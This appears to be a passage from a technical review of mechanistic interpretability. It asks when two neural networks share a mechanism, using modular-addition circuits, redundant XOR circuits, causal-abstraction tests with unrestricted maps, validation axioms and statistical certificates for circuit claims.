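McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza implement the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Each condition selects a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder.

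The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split up like this. Networks can still use sets of numbers that they treat as similar, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. For example, a unit that responds to x with cos(2π · 17x/59) responds nearly equally to 0 and 7, because 17 × 7 is 119, one more than twice 59. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore neighbours for this unit, though a unit with another frequency would order them differently.

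A network can find the right answer by combining several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had three main circles, with frequencies k = 17, 3 and 44. If the correct answer is 0, the wrong answer 7 scores 0.99 under the Clock formula with k = 17, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. But 7 scores only −0.62 with k = 3 and 0.19 with k = 44, so its total is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

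McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their bound shows that five frequencies for a modulus of 59, or seven for a modulus of 590, are enough to give the correct answer at least a 90% chance of leading every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum possible score. The theorem uses Clock-form scores, without Pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't cover the weak scores that Pizza gives to nearly opposite pairs.

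They also trained standard transformers, transformers with constant attention, and simpler feedforward networks, with one to four layers and many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. For a modulus of 66, which allows exact cosets, all architectures favoured frequencies that produce them. They then replaced the units' responses with fitted waves, and in a large share of the settings the networks still answered every question correctly. This shows that the waves preserve enough information to solve the task, but causal abstraction would also require that changing one group of units has the effect the algorithm predicts.

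At this stage, the researchers still described the Clock and Pizza circuits as very different, comparing them to two graph-search programs that follow the same procedure but store their data differently. The word "universal" in the title therefore refers to the abstract algorithm, not the circuits.

In a later paper, several of the same researchers rejected the difference between the circuits too. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, group all first-layer units that have the same frequency and study each group as a whole. They model the input to each unit, before its activation function, as

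cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of a and b on the circle, and φ and ψ are shifts that the unit learns. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. However many units the group has, their inputs depend only on these two numbers, so the group represents each pair by a point in a disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group keeps all four coordinates of the two original points, so the represented pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock algorithm would require the group to represent the summed angle, which it does not do in either case.

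Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks to check that they fit this model, along with a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the analysed group, and the points formed a disc. The Clock network's units also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern previously associated with Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

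They go further and treat the disc and the torus as two versions of one solution, because flattening the torus gives the disc. But flattening discards information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have different sums and sit at different points on the torus, but both land on the centre of the disc. The two shapes therefore count as the same only if we ignore which pairs a network can distinguish at this stage.

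The case that Clock and Pizza networks share a circuit is strong for the geometry of the first layer, but some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements still separate them. The researchers compared architectures using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. On Zhong and colleagues' measure of small changes to the inputs, networks with constant attention were 0.775 away from networks with standard attention, which were 0.969 away from networks that simply add the two points. Some units in the standard-attention networks also responded to a + b directly, as expected under the Clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that these networks use attention as a weak form of multiplication.

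Networks can also differ in the shape of their waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealised networks from cosine waves, from square waves, and from a mixture of the two. It proves that all three designs almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of hidden units grows. The designs can match at a resolution that records only each wave's frequency and shifts, but they differ when we compare the waves' values.

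The table below gives the verdict on Clock and Pizza networks for each choice of level and resolution.

| Causal level | Resolution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Chosen answers on ordinary inputs | The same |
| Input and output | Scores, precise enough to show the effect of a − b | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Circles in the embedding | Right and wrong answers after removing circles | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
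| Groups of first-layer units with the same frequency | Overall shape, such as disc or torus | The same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The same groups of units | Exact distribution of the inputs that activate them most | Slightly different |
| Approximate cosets | Which sets of numbers the units respond to, ignoring how the weights produce the response | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
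| Individual weights | Exact values | Different, even for two Pizza networks |

### Rival explanations of group multiplication

The integers under modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined under certain rules. The permutations of a list form another, in which two permutations are combined by doing one after the other. Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to combine elements of such groups.

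Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same algorithm for every group, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles, as the Clock algorithm does. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then reverse-engineered networks trained in the same way on permutations and concluded that they use cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues regard this as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

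The two explanations can overlap, as permutations of three objects show. One coset contains all permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 2. In the usual matrix for a permutation, the entry in row 2 and column 1 is 1 for exactly these permutations and 0 for the others. The full matrix therefore lists the permutation's coset memberships. To find out whether applying one permutation and then another moves an object from place 1 to place 3, we look for a place j such that the first moves it from 1 to j and the second from j to 3. Matrix multiplication does the same calculation by adding the products over all j.

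This doesn't show that the trained networks work this way, and networks could use other matrices. But it means finding cosets in a network doesn't rule out matrix multiplication. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to specify which variables they treat as causes, such as individual coset memberships or whole matrices, and intervene on those.

Later researchers tried to unify the explanations instead of choosing one, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations. They didn't test the many groups whose structure lies between these two cases, so their conjecture doesn't settle the dispute for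 groups in general.

### Tolerance

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm or each other exactly, so researchers have to decide how much error to accept, and this tolerance is part of the resolution. Suppose we use the Clock formula to describe a Pizza network on the 12-hour clock. The largest errors for the pairs in the earlier table are 0, 0.13, 0.50 and 1, respectively. The description is therefore acceptable for the first two pairs at a tolerance of 0.2, and for all of them at a tolerance of 1. But at a tolerance of 1, a rule that gives every answer a score of 0 is also acceptable, because the correct scores never exceed 1 in absolute value.

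Sun and Toneva point out that, in their framework, raising the permitted error can only add to the set of networks that count as implementing an interpretation. If the permitted error is large enough, every network implements every interpretation, so asking whether two networks share one is pointless.

Allowing a tolerance also means that sameness may no longer be transitive. With exact matches, if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but this can fail when the matches are approximate. If three networks score 0, 0.08 and 0.16 on some measure and we tolerate differences of up to 0.1, the middle network matches both of the others, but they don't match each other.

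Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' data contain a real example. For each unit, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, and then compared the distributions of these pairs between architectures. They obtained the following distances:

| Architectures compared | Distance | Within a tolerance of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition and constant attention | 0.097 | Yes |
| Constant attention and standard attention | 0.034 | Yes |
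| Simple addition and standard attention | 0.124 | No |

The researchers don't propose a tolerance of 0.10. All three architectures would match at a tolerance of 0.13, but only the two types of transformer would match at 0.05.

The same problem affects Sun and Toneva's definition of approximate equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent within ε if every implementation of each is less than ε from some implementation of the other. If A and B are equivalent within 0.1, and so are B and C, we can conclude only that A and C are equivalent within 0.2. For most distance measures, errors can add up like this along a chain of any length.

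This makes it hard to sort networks into groups that share a mechanism. One solution is to require every pair in a group to be within the tolerance, but then a network may qualify for two groups. In the example above, the constant-attention networks could be grouped with either of the other two architectures, but all three couldn't form one group.

Another solution is to use a fixed cutoff, which always produces separate groups. Zhong and colleagues report that distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for Clock. With a cutoff of 0.4, networks scoring 0.39 and 0.41 would get different labels, while networks scoring 0.01 and 0.39 would get the same one. But they used 0.6 when they drew the boundary between the two algorithms for networks with different amounts of attention, so a network scoring 0.5 would be labeled Clock under one cutoff and Pizza under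 the other. They also suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles following Clock and others following Pizza, which a single label would hide.

Developers who update a model repeatedly create a chain of comparisons. Suppose each version differs from the previous one by 0.03, and an auditor accepts differences of up to 0.1. Every update passes, but the fourth updated version may differ from the original by 0.12. If the auditor analysed the original's mechanism, they need to compare each new version with the original, not just with the version before it.

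## Can one network fit several different mechanisms?

Several mechanisms may fit the same network even after we fix the level and the tolerance. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate mechanisms and found that mechanisms are not always identifiable in this sense. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, writing that researchers can align several algorithms with one network, and one algorithm with different parts of it.

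### Two circuits for one task

Researchers can look for a mechanism by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. The first method already gives several answers for the following network, which computes the XOR of two bits a and b.

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = a + b

h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

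s = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The network answers 1 if s is greater than ½ and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four hidden units can be kept or set to 0, which gives sixteen possible circuits. Six of them give the right answer on all four inputs: the full network, every set of three units that includes h₄, the pair h₁ and h₂, and the pair h₃ and h₄. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because the two pairs are equally small. They have no unit in common, and they suggest different algorithms. The first pair checks for "a without b, or b without a", and the second checks for "at least one, but not both".

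A single circuit can have several interpretations too. In the second pair, we could read h₃ as the number of ones or as whether there is at least one. Both readings predict the circuit's answer after every swap of h₃ or h₄ between inputs.

The full network runs both pairs in parallel, much like the network Sun and Toneva build by averaging two others. Removing h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone changes no answers. Removing h₄ changes the answer on (1, 1), because s is then 2. The circuit made of h₁ and h₂ is therefore sufficient for the task, but it leaves out h₄, the only unit whose removal alone changes an answer of the full network.

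*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes experiments on when such equivalent circuits arise. The researchers trained small feedforward networks on Boolean tasks and varied the architecture and training. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was a strong predictor, and on simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits.

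These counts need careful interpretation because a wider layer has more subsets to choose from. If we added a unit with no effect to the XOR network, the number of successful circuits would double from six to twelve, while the two smallest circuits would stay the same. A large count can therefore come from a single pathway combined with many optional units. Circuits that barely overlap are better evidence of separate explanations than a large count is.

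Large language models also have circuits of this kind. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that perform well on common benchmark tasks but share very little structure, and finds them with all the major discovery methods. One circuit has only three connections, none of which is indispensable on its own. The paper proposes superposition as the explanation, in which a network stores many features in overlapping directions of the same activations. It argues theoretically that superposition leads to low-overlap circuits under mild assumptions.

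### A map that does the computing

Starting with an algorithm and searching for it in a network has a more general problem. To look for a variable, Sutter and colleagues use an invertible map to express a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the variable. To swap the variable's value between two runs, they apply the map to the hidden states from both, copy the variable's coordinates from one to the other, and apply the inverse map. The rest of the network then computes the output from the resulting hidden state.

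Sutter and colleagues prove, under four further assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must preserve enough information to identify the input. Every output must be reachable from every layer by some choice of activations. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer. The theorem covers interventions that insert values produced by some input, either alone or combined with earlier interventions of the same kind.

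The maximum network from the first section outputs half the sum of h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a) and h₃ = a + b. It failed the test for compare-and-pick with a simple map, but we can make it pass with an unrestricted map.

Let the inputs be positive whole numbers. The hidden state determines a and b, so a map can translate every natural hidden state into three coordinates: the answer to "is a at least as large as b?", a, and b. If we copy the "yes" from the run on (9, 1) into the run on (2, 5), we get (yes, 2, 5). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. Compare-and-pick would return the first number, 2, so we choose a hidden state whose units add up to 4.

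| Run | Map coordinates | Hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | (no, 2, 5) | (0, 3, 7) | 5 |
| 9, 1 | (yes, 9, 1) | (8, 0, 10) | 9 |
| 2, 5 with "yes" copied in | (yes, 2, 5) | (1, 5, −2) | 2 |
| 9, 1 with "no" copied in | (no, 9, 1) | (2, 9, −9) | 1 |

The general rule sends (yes, a, b) to (1, b, 2a − 1 − b) when a is smaller than b, and (no, a, b) to (2, a, 2b − 2 − a) otherwise. These states are distinct from each other and from natural ones, in which h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. We can therefore extend the rule to an invertible map, and the interchange intervention accuracy for compare-and-pick is 100%.

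After each swap, the network only adds three numbers and halves the result. The inverse map selects a or b and returns activations that make the network output that number. The theorem's proof applies the same method layer by layer. Each layer preserves the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm's variables should be. It can then always return a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, because every output is reachable.

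The assumptions can fail in practice. Computers' limited numerical precision can erase information about the input, and some language models can't produce every possible token as their top choice. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions still hold well enough in common cases. They also prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely preserve their inputs if activations are exact real numbers.

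### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In their first task, hierarchical equality, a network receives four vectors and should answer yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. They trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer and tested an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them.

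With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stored the two equalities there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. When the researchers applied the most complex map to the first layer of a randomly initialised network, before any training, accuracy exceeded 80% in the best of five runs. As training progressed, simpler maps also reached high accuracy.

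The second task was indirect-object identification, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached essentially perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. It could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so these experiments go beyond it.

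One algorithm for the equality task, which first copies the first vector and then does everything else in one step, failed to align well, staying near 50% with every type of map. Additional experiments suggest that the map was too small, since the first vector seems to be present in the hidden states. So although the theorem guarantees that a map exists, a particular training run may not find one.

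Interchange intervention accuracy in these experiments measures how well the map and the network perform together. An untrained network has learned nothing about equality or names, so the map must have learned whatever lets it succeed there. The accuracy depends on how much information the layer preserves, how easily the map can steer the later layers, and which data the map is trained on, because training rewards the map for producing the algorithm's answers. A high score therefore supports a claim about the network only to the extent that the map couldn't have produced that score alone.

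One way to check this is to train the same kind of map on a random network of the same size and compare the scores. If a map gets 95% on a trained network and 90% on a random one, training the network accounts for little of the map's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same difficulty with probes. Some compared probes with controls for memorisation, and others measured how accuracy changes with the probe's complexity, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

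### The wrong cause

A very simple map can also give the wrong mechanism if the inputs are too limited. Interpretability researchers have discussed a puzzle about a system with two input bits, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ into x₃ and x₂ into x₄, then copies x₃ into its output, x₅. Nothing reads x₄, so x₂ doesn't affect the output.

Suppose the only inputs we consider are (0, 0) and (1, 1). We describe the system with a chain of three variables, y₁ → y₂ → y₃, where each copies the one before it. We match y₁ to x₂, y₂ to x₃ and y₃ to x₅. On both inputs, all three variables have the right values. If we set x₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output becomes 1, and setting y₂ to 1 has the same effect. So the chain passes every test that intervenes on its middle variable, although it represents x₂ as the cause of the output.

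The error shows on the input (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 because x₂ is 0, but the system outputs 1. Restricting the chain to inputs where x₁ equals x₂ makes its predictions correct, but it still misidentifies the input the system uses. Khanzadeh and colleagues' coloured digits raise the same problem in a trained network, because colour predicts the answers on the observed images even if the network uses shape.

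### Same results, different steps

The test can also miss a difference in how a network computes a variable, even when the variable is in the right place. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, discuss a case in which a network computes 1/x₀ and the interpretation has x₀ in its place. A simple version, with positive inputs, is

Network: u = 1/x₀, y = x₁/u

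Interpretation: v = x₀, y = v x₁

On the inputs x₀ = 4 and x₁ = 3, u is 0.25, v is 4, and both outputs are 12. If we copy u from a run with x₀ = 2, the network outputs 3/0.5 = 6. Copying v from the same run gives 2 × 3 = 6. The outputs agree after every such swap, because the test never compares u with v.

Causal scrubbing, a related method, has the same problem. It replaces an activation with its value on another input that the interpretation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network still performs well. Two inputs are equivalent here if they have the same x₀. They then also have the same 1/x₀, so the replacement changes nothing.

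Scheurer and colleagues raised this problem in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023). A commenter replied that the method can still distinguish some algorithms that produce the same results. If an interpretation treats sorting as a single step, the test can't distinguish quicksort from mergesort, which sort a list in different ways. If it divides quicksort into several steps, the test should fail on a network that uses mergesort. But dividing the interpretation into steps doesn't help with u and v, since they already belong to a single elementary step.

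We could also deny that the example shows two mechanisms. The number 0.25 may be the network's code for 4, just as two conjugate systems can use different coordinates. The difference matters if someone disturbs the stored value. Adding 0.1 to u in the example lowers the output from 12 to about 8.6, while adding 0.1 to v raises it to 12.3. An exact translation therefore matches an addition to u with a different change to v. That is acceptable unless the comparison requires additions to match additions.

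### Checking the steps directly

Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms that compare intermediate states as well as outputs. They divide the network and the interpretation into the same number of stages. For each stage, one function translates the network's activations into the interpretation's values, and another translates them back. The interpretation must satisfy the following conditions on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a chosen distribution.

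| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After each stage, the interpretation's state matches the network's translated state |
| Component equivalence | The states also match if the interpretation performs only that stage, starting from the network's translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network gives the same output if the interpretation performs all stages up to that point |
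| Component replaceability | The network gives the same output if the interpretation performs only that stage |

Testing stages one at a time isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If each of 50 stages is wrong on 2% of inputs and the errors fall on different inputs, the complete interpretation could be wrong on every input. The two prefix axioms test for this accumulation.

If the translations must be linear, the interpretation that replaces 1/x₀ with x₀ fails prefix equivalence. The translation would have to turn u = 1/x₀ into v = x₀, and no straight line does this for more than two values of x₀. For example, v = 3 − 2u is correct for x₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2, but gives 2.5 instead of 4 for x₀ = 4. If the translations are unrestricted, they can compute the reciprocal, and the interpretation passes again. Palumbo and colleagues argue that an analyst would then prefer the original interpretation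 because it keeps the complexity out of the translation. This preference is reasonable, but it isn't part of the axioms.

The researchers tried the axioms on a transformer trained to decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable. Each formula combines ten conditions on up to five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables meets all ten. The model was correct on 99.76% of test formulas. In their interpretation, its first block collects the conditions, and 34 units in its second block respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Any one of these units can make the model answer "satisfiable".

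The 34 units were described in two ways. In the simple description, each unit responds if at least one assignment from a list satisfies the formula. The more complex description uses decision trees, so an assignment can also reduce a unit's response. The error rates below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| Description of the units | Wrong intermediate state | Changed output when the description replaces the first two stages |
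|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A test of outputs alone would favour the simple description, even though it is much worse at predicting what the units do. The translation back into activations also helped both descriptions. Palumbo and colleagues had to set active units above the threshold for counting them as active. Without this amplification, the error rates in the last column rose to 13.5% and 24.9%.

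They also applied the axioms to a transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained to add numbers modulo 113 and had interpreted as using an algorithm similar to the Clock. The interpretation passed with no errors on the test data, but only when the researchers counted intermediate states as equal if they had the same later effects. When they compared intermediate values rounded to one decimal place, the states never matched reliably, and the error bound was 100%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could therefore still be right to doubt that networks compute the Clock's summed angle. Treating states with the same later effects as equal makes the internal check easier to pass, but also more like a check of outputs.

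### What each remedy removes

None of the proposed remedies removes all four counterexamples.

| Remedy | Two circuits for XOR | Compare-and-pick in the maximum network | x₂ as the cause | x₀ in place of 1/x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | No | Yes | No | Only with a check of internal values |
| Held-out inputs | No | No | Only if some have x₁ ≠ x₂ | No |
| More interventions | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Only if additions must match additions |
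| Accounting for every component | Yes | No | Yes, if we read the rules from the wiring | No |
| Axioms for internal steps | No | Only with restricted translations | No | Only with restricted translations |

If we allow only linear maps, compare-and-pick does not fit the maximum network. When we swap the comparison between two inputs, the output must stay the same if the first number is larger in both or the second is larger in both, whatever the gaps and sums are. The only linear swaps that meet this requirement never change the output, so they fail whenever swapping the comparison should change it.

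This remedy assumes that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks don't, including work on the non-linear encoding of syntax. They see some support for linear maps in their own results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map was near-perfect throughout. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps.

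Tests on held-out inputs work best at catching maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on indirect-object identification, the map's accuracy was low. In other experiments, the maps did generalise to new test data. The map for compare-and-pick in the table above also works for every pair of positive whole numbers, because it follows a rule. Held-out tests therefore can't expose a misleading map that generalises, and they can only reveal errors that appear on the chosen inputs. For example, new pairs with x₁ equal to x₂ would never reveal the wrong cause.

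A larger set of interventions rules out the wrong cause directly. If we start from (0, 0) and set only x₂ to 1, the output stays at 0, contrary to the chain's prediction. In the XOR network, setting h₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0) changes the answer to 1, so a description that mentions only h₁ and h₂ is incomplete. This approach assumes that the added interventions are fair tests, which is controversial when they create unnatural activations. The larger set may also rule out some of the maps that Sutter and colleagues' theorem permits, because the proof covers only values that inputs can produce. But a more elaborate map might still pass.

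If we require an explanation to account for every component, it has to mention both pairs of units in the XOR network. Testing each component separately isn't enough, because removing h₁ or h₃ alone changes no answers, while removing both makes the network answer 0 on (1, 0). Palumbo and colleagues describe the same problem for redundant parts of a network, where one part can hide an error in the description of the other. They sketch an axiom that replaces any combination of components at once, but say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form. A network with 40 components has more than a trillion combinations. The requirement also assumes that we have divided the network into suitable components and that the complete explanation is still simple enough to understand.

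Both small XOR circuits satisfy the axioms for internal steps. We can translate the hidden state into either pair's two variables, then translate back with the other pair set to 0, and every answer remains correct. Treating x₂ as the cause also satisfies the axioms, because they only require agreement on the chosen input distribution. The axioms assume a suitable distribution, a restricted set of translations, and a sensible rule for when two intermediate states count as equal.

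### Do we need a single explanation?

Some researchers are willing to accept several explanations of the same network. They consider an explanation good if it serves its purpose, such as predicting the network's behaviour or showing how to change it. If two explanations do this equally well, they see no need to decide which is the real one. The two XOR circuits partly support this view, since each correctly describes part of what the network does, and a longer description can include both.

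The main objection is that explanations can fit every test we have run and still predict different results for the next intervention. Someone who knows only the circuit of h₁ and h₂ might delete h₄ to save memory and find that the network now gives the wrong answer on (1, 1). Someone who believes that x₂ causes the output might monitor x₂ for tampering and miss every change to x₁. Both explanations were adequate for their original purpose but not for the new one. If the maps are unrestricted, it also becomes too easy to find a mechanism that fits. Philosophers have raised the same problem about what it means for a physical system to implement a computation.

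A network can have several explanations without conflict if they can be combined or if they describe the same process at different levels. If they predict different results for the same intervention, at most one can be right about it, and performing the intervention can rule out the others. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. A researcher with good reason to expect linear representations can restrict the maps to linear ones. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

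## How can sameness be tested with finitely many experiments?

The definitions of sameness in earlier sections cover every input and every allowed intervention, but researchers can test only a sample. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher could swap each pair between any two of an unlimited number of prompts. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure gives an answer after a limited number of interventions, but it needs a list of candidate models that includes the true one.

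Sun and Toneva compare two networks directly, without using the list or naming either network's algorithm. He et al. and Asiaee start with a stated claim about a mechanism and work out how many experiments are needed to support it.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva's method, Congruity, alters components that play no part in a behaviour. Each alteration gives a variant of the network with different activations but the same mechanism, so a collection of variants shows how much activations can differ while the mechanism stays the same. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should resemble a variant of the other about as much as it resembles other variants of its own network.

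In each round, the method draws two variants of network A and two of network B. It adds 1 to a running total s if the two variants of A are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of B, and another 1 if the same is true with A and B exchanged. After n rounds,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other network's variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If each comparison is equally likely to go either way, s/n and congruity are both about 1.

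However, the two halves of the total can cancel out. Suppose all variants of A have nearly the same activations, while each variant of B is at a distance of 1 from A's variants and 1.4 from other variants of B. The comparison for A then adds 1 in every round and the comparison for B adds 0. Congruity is 1, although no variant of A resembles any variant of B. Sun and Toneva list widely scattered variants as a case in which the comparison can fail. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal this failure.

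The first test of Congruity used the 600 permutation-detection transformers, for which the right answer was known. The four sorting procedures differ in what they do with the sorted list. For example, one checks that all the gaps between neighbours are equal, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. One of the counting procedures replaces each number with the number of smaller entries, then looks for a repeat. The 100 variants of each procedure had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer.

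Variants of the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, which share a step, and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. Sun and Toneva therefore suggest that the score could serve as a graded measure. Whether 0.43 counts as "the same" depends on whether the mechanism we want to compare includes the check after sorting.

The experiment on indirect-object identification used ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model. In each variant, the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit were replaced with those from a prompt in which the two names were swapped. Activations were then compared on 200 sentences. These comparisons gave high scores within each family and a low score between the two.

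The same method can compare two tasks within one network. Sun and Toneva asked whether GPT-2 predicts some kinds of words the same way it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for all words and symbols together, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, though. The baseline here, 0.48, is higher than the average within the sorting group.

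### What Congruity assumes

To make variants, we have to know which components don't matter. In the experiment on names, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that earlier researchers had found. They point out that it is enough to find individual components whose removal leaves the behaviour unchanged, without finding a full circuit. But removing components one at a time can mislead when some are redundant. In the XOR network from the previous section, removing h₁, h₂ or h₃ alone changes no answers, so all three would pass as unimportant, but a supposed variant that altered all of them could no longer do the task.

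The choice of components also fixes the causal level. Sun and Toneva proved that any two networks with the same outputs match at some level, so a comparison has to exclude most levels. Congruity excludes them through the choice of permitted alterations, and Sun and Toneva say that researchers know surprisingly little about how to make that choice.

The method also assumes that similarity can be measured with linear maps. It measures the distance between two networks by how well a linear map can turn the activations of each into those of the other. Congruity may therefore separate two networks that differ only in how they encode a value, such as one that stores x and one that stores 1/x. Sun and Toneva note that one could use a more flexible measure, but Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that very flexible maps would make too many networks look alike.

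Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect the similarity of activations to ε, the distance within which two interpretations are equivalent. Let d be the distance between two networks' activations. Under several assumptions,

ε ≥ (d − c) / (L + 1)

where c allows for differences in outputs and for activations that are not linearly related to the outputs, and L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. If d is 0.9, c is 0.3 and L is 2, then ε is at least 0.2, so the mechanisms differ by at least that much.

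The upper bound on ε also includes d and c, but it adds the largest distance between two implementations of the first interpretation and the corresponding distance for the second. If each of these distances is 2, the upper bound in the same example is more than 5, and it would be above 4 even if d were zero. These distances tend to be large because a high-level algorithm can usually be implemented in very different ways. Under these bounds, dissimilar activations are therefore better evidence of a difference than similar activations are of sameness.

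### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues study claims that are either true or false, such as "some pair of attention heads carries the answer in more than 90% of swaps". They define a certificate of level α as a rule for when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs and however the researcher chooses the next intervention.

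Many possible mechanisms would make the claim false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose experimental results look most like those of the true mechanism, and He and colleagues measure how different these results are. Suppose a certain experiment gives the result x with probability P(x) under the true mechanism and Q(x) under a false one. The average evidence from one trial is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

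With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The information distance D* is this average for the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials optimally among the available experiments.

To keep the chance of asserting a false claim below α, a researcher who is sure to assert the true claim eventually has to collect at least log(1/α) nats of evidence on average. Each trial contributes at most D* on average, so the average number of trials is at least

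log(1/α) / D*

For example, if α is 0.05 and D* is 0.1 nats, then ln(1/α) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the claim needs at least 3.0/0.1 = 30 trials on average. If D* is 0.01 nats, it needs at least 300.

He and colleagues also give a procedure that approaches this bound as α gets smaller. After each trial, it divides the probability of the results so far, averaged over many possible mechanisms, by their probability under the false mechanism that best explains them. The researcher asserts the claim once this ratio reaches 1/α. The guarantee doesn't depend on a correct initial guess about the mechanism or on a number of trials fixed in advance. One version learns during the experiment how to divide the trials. At an α of 0.05, practical certificates needed more trials than the bound, typically between 3.5 and 19 times as many for circuit claims.

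### When more trials don't help

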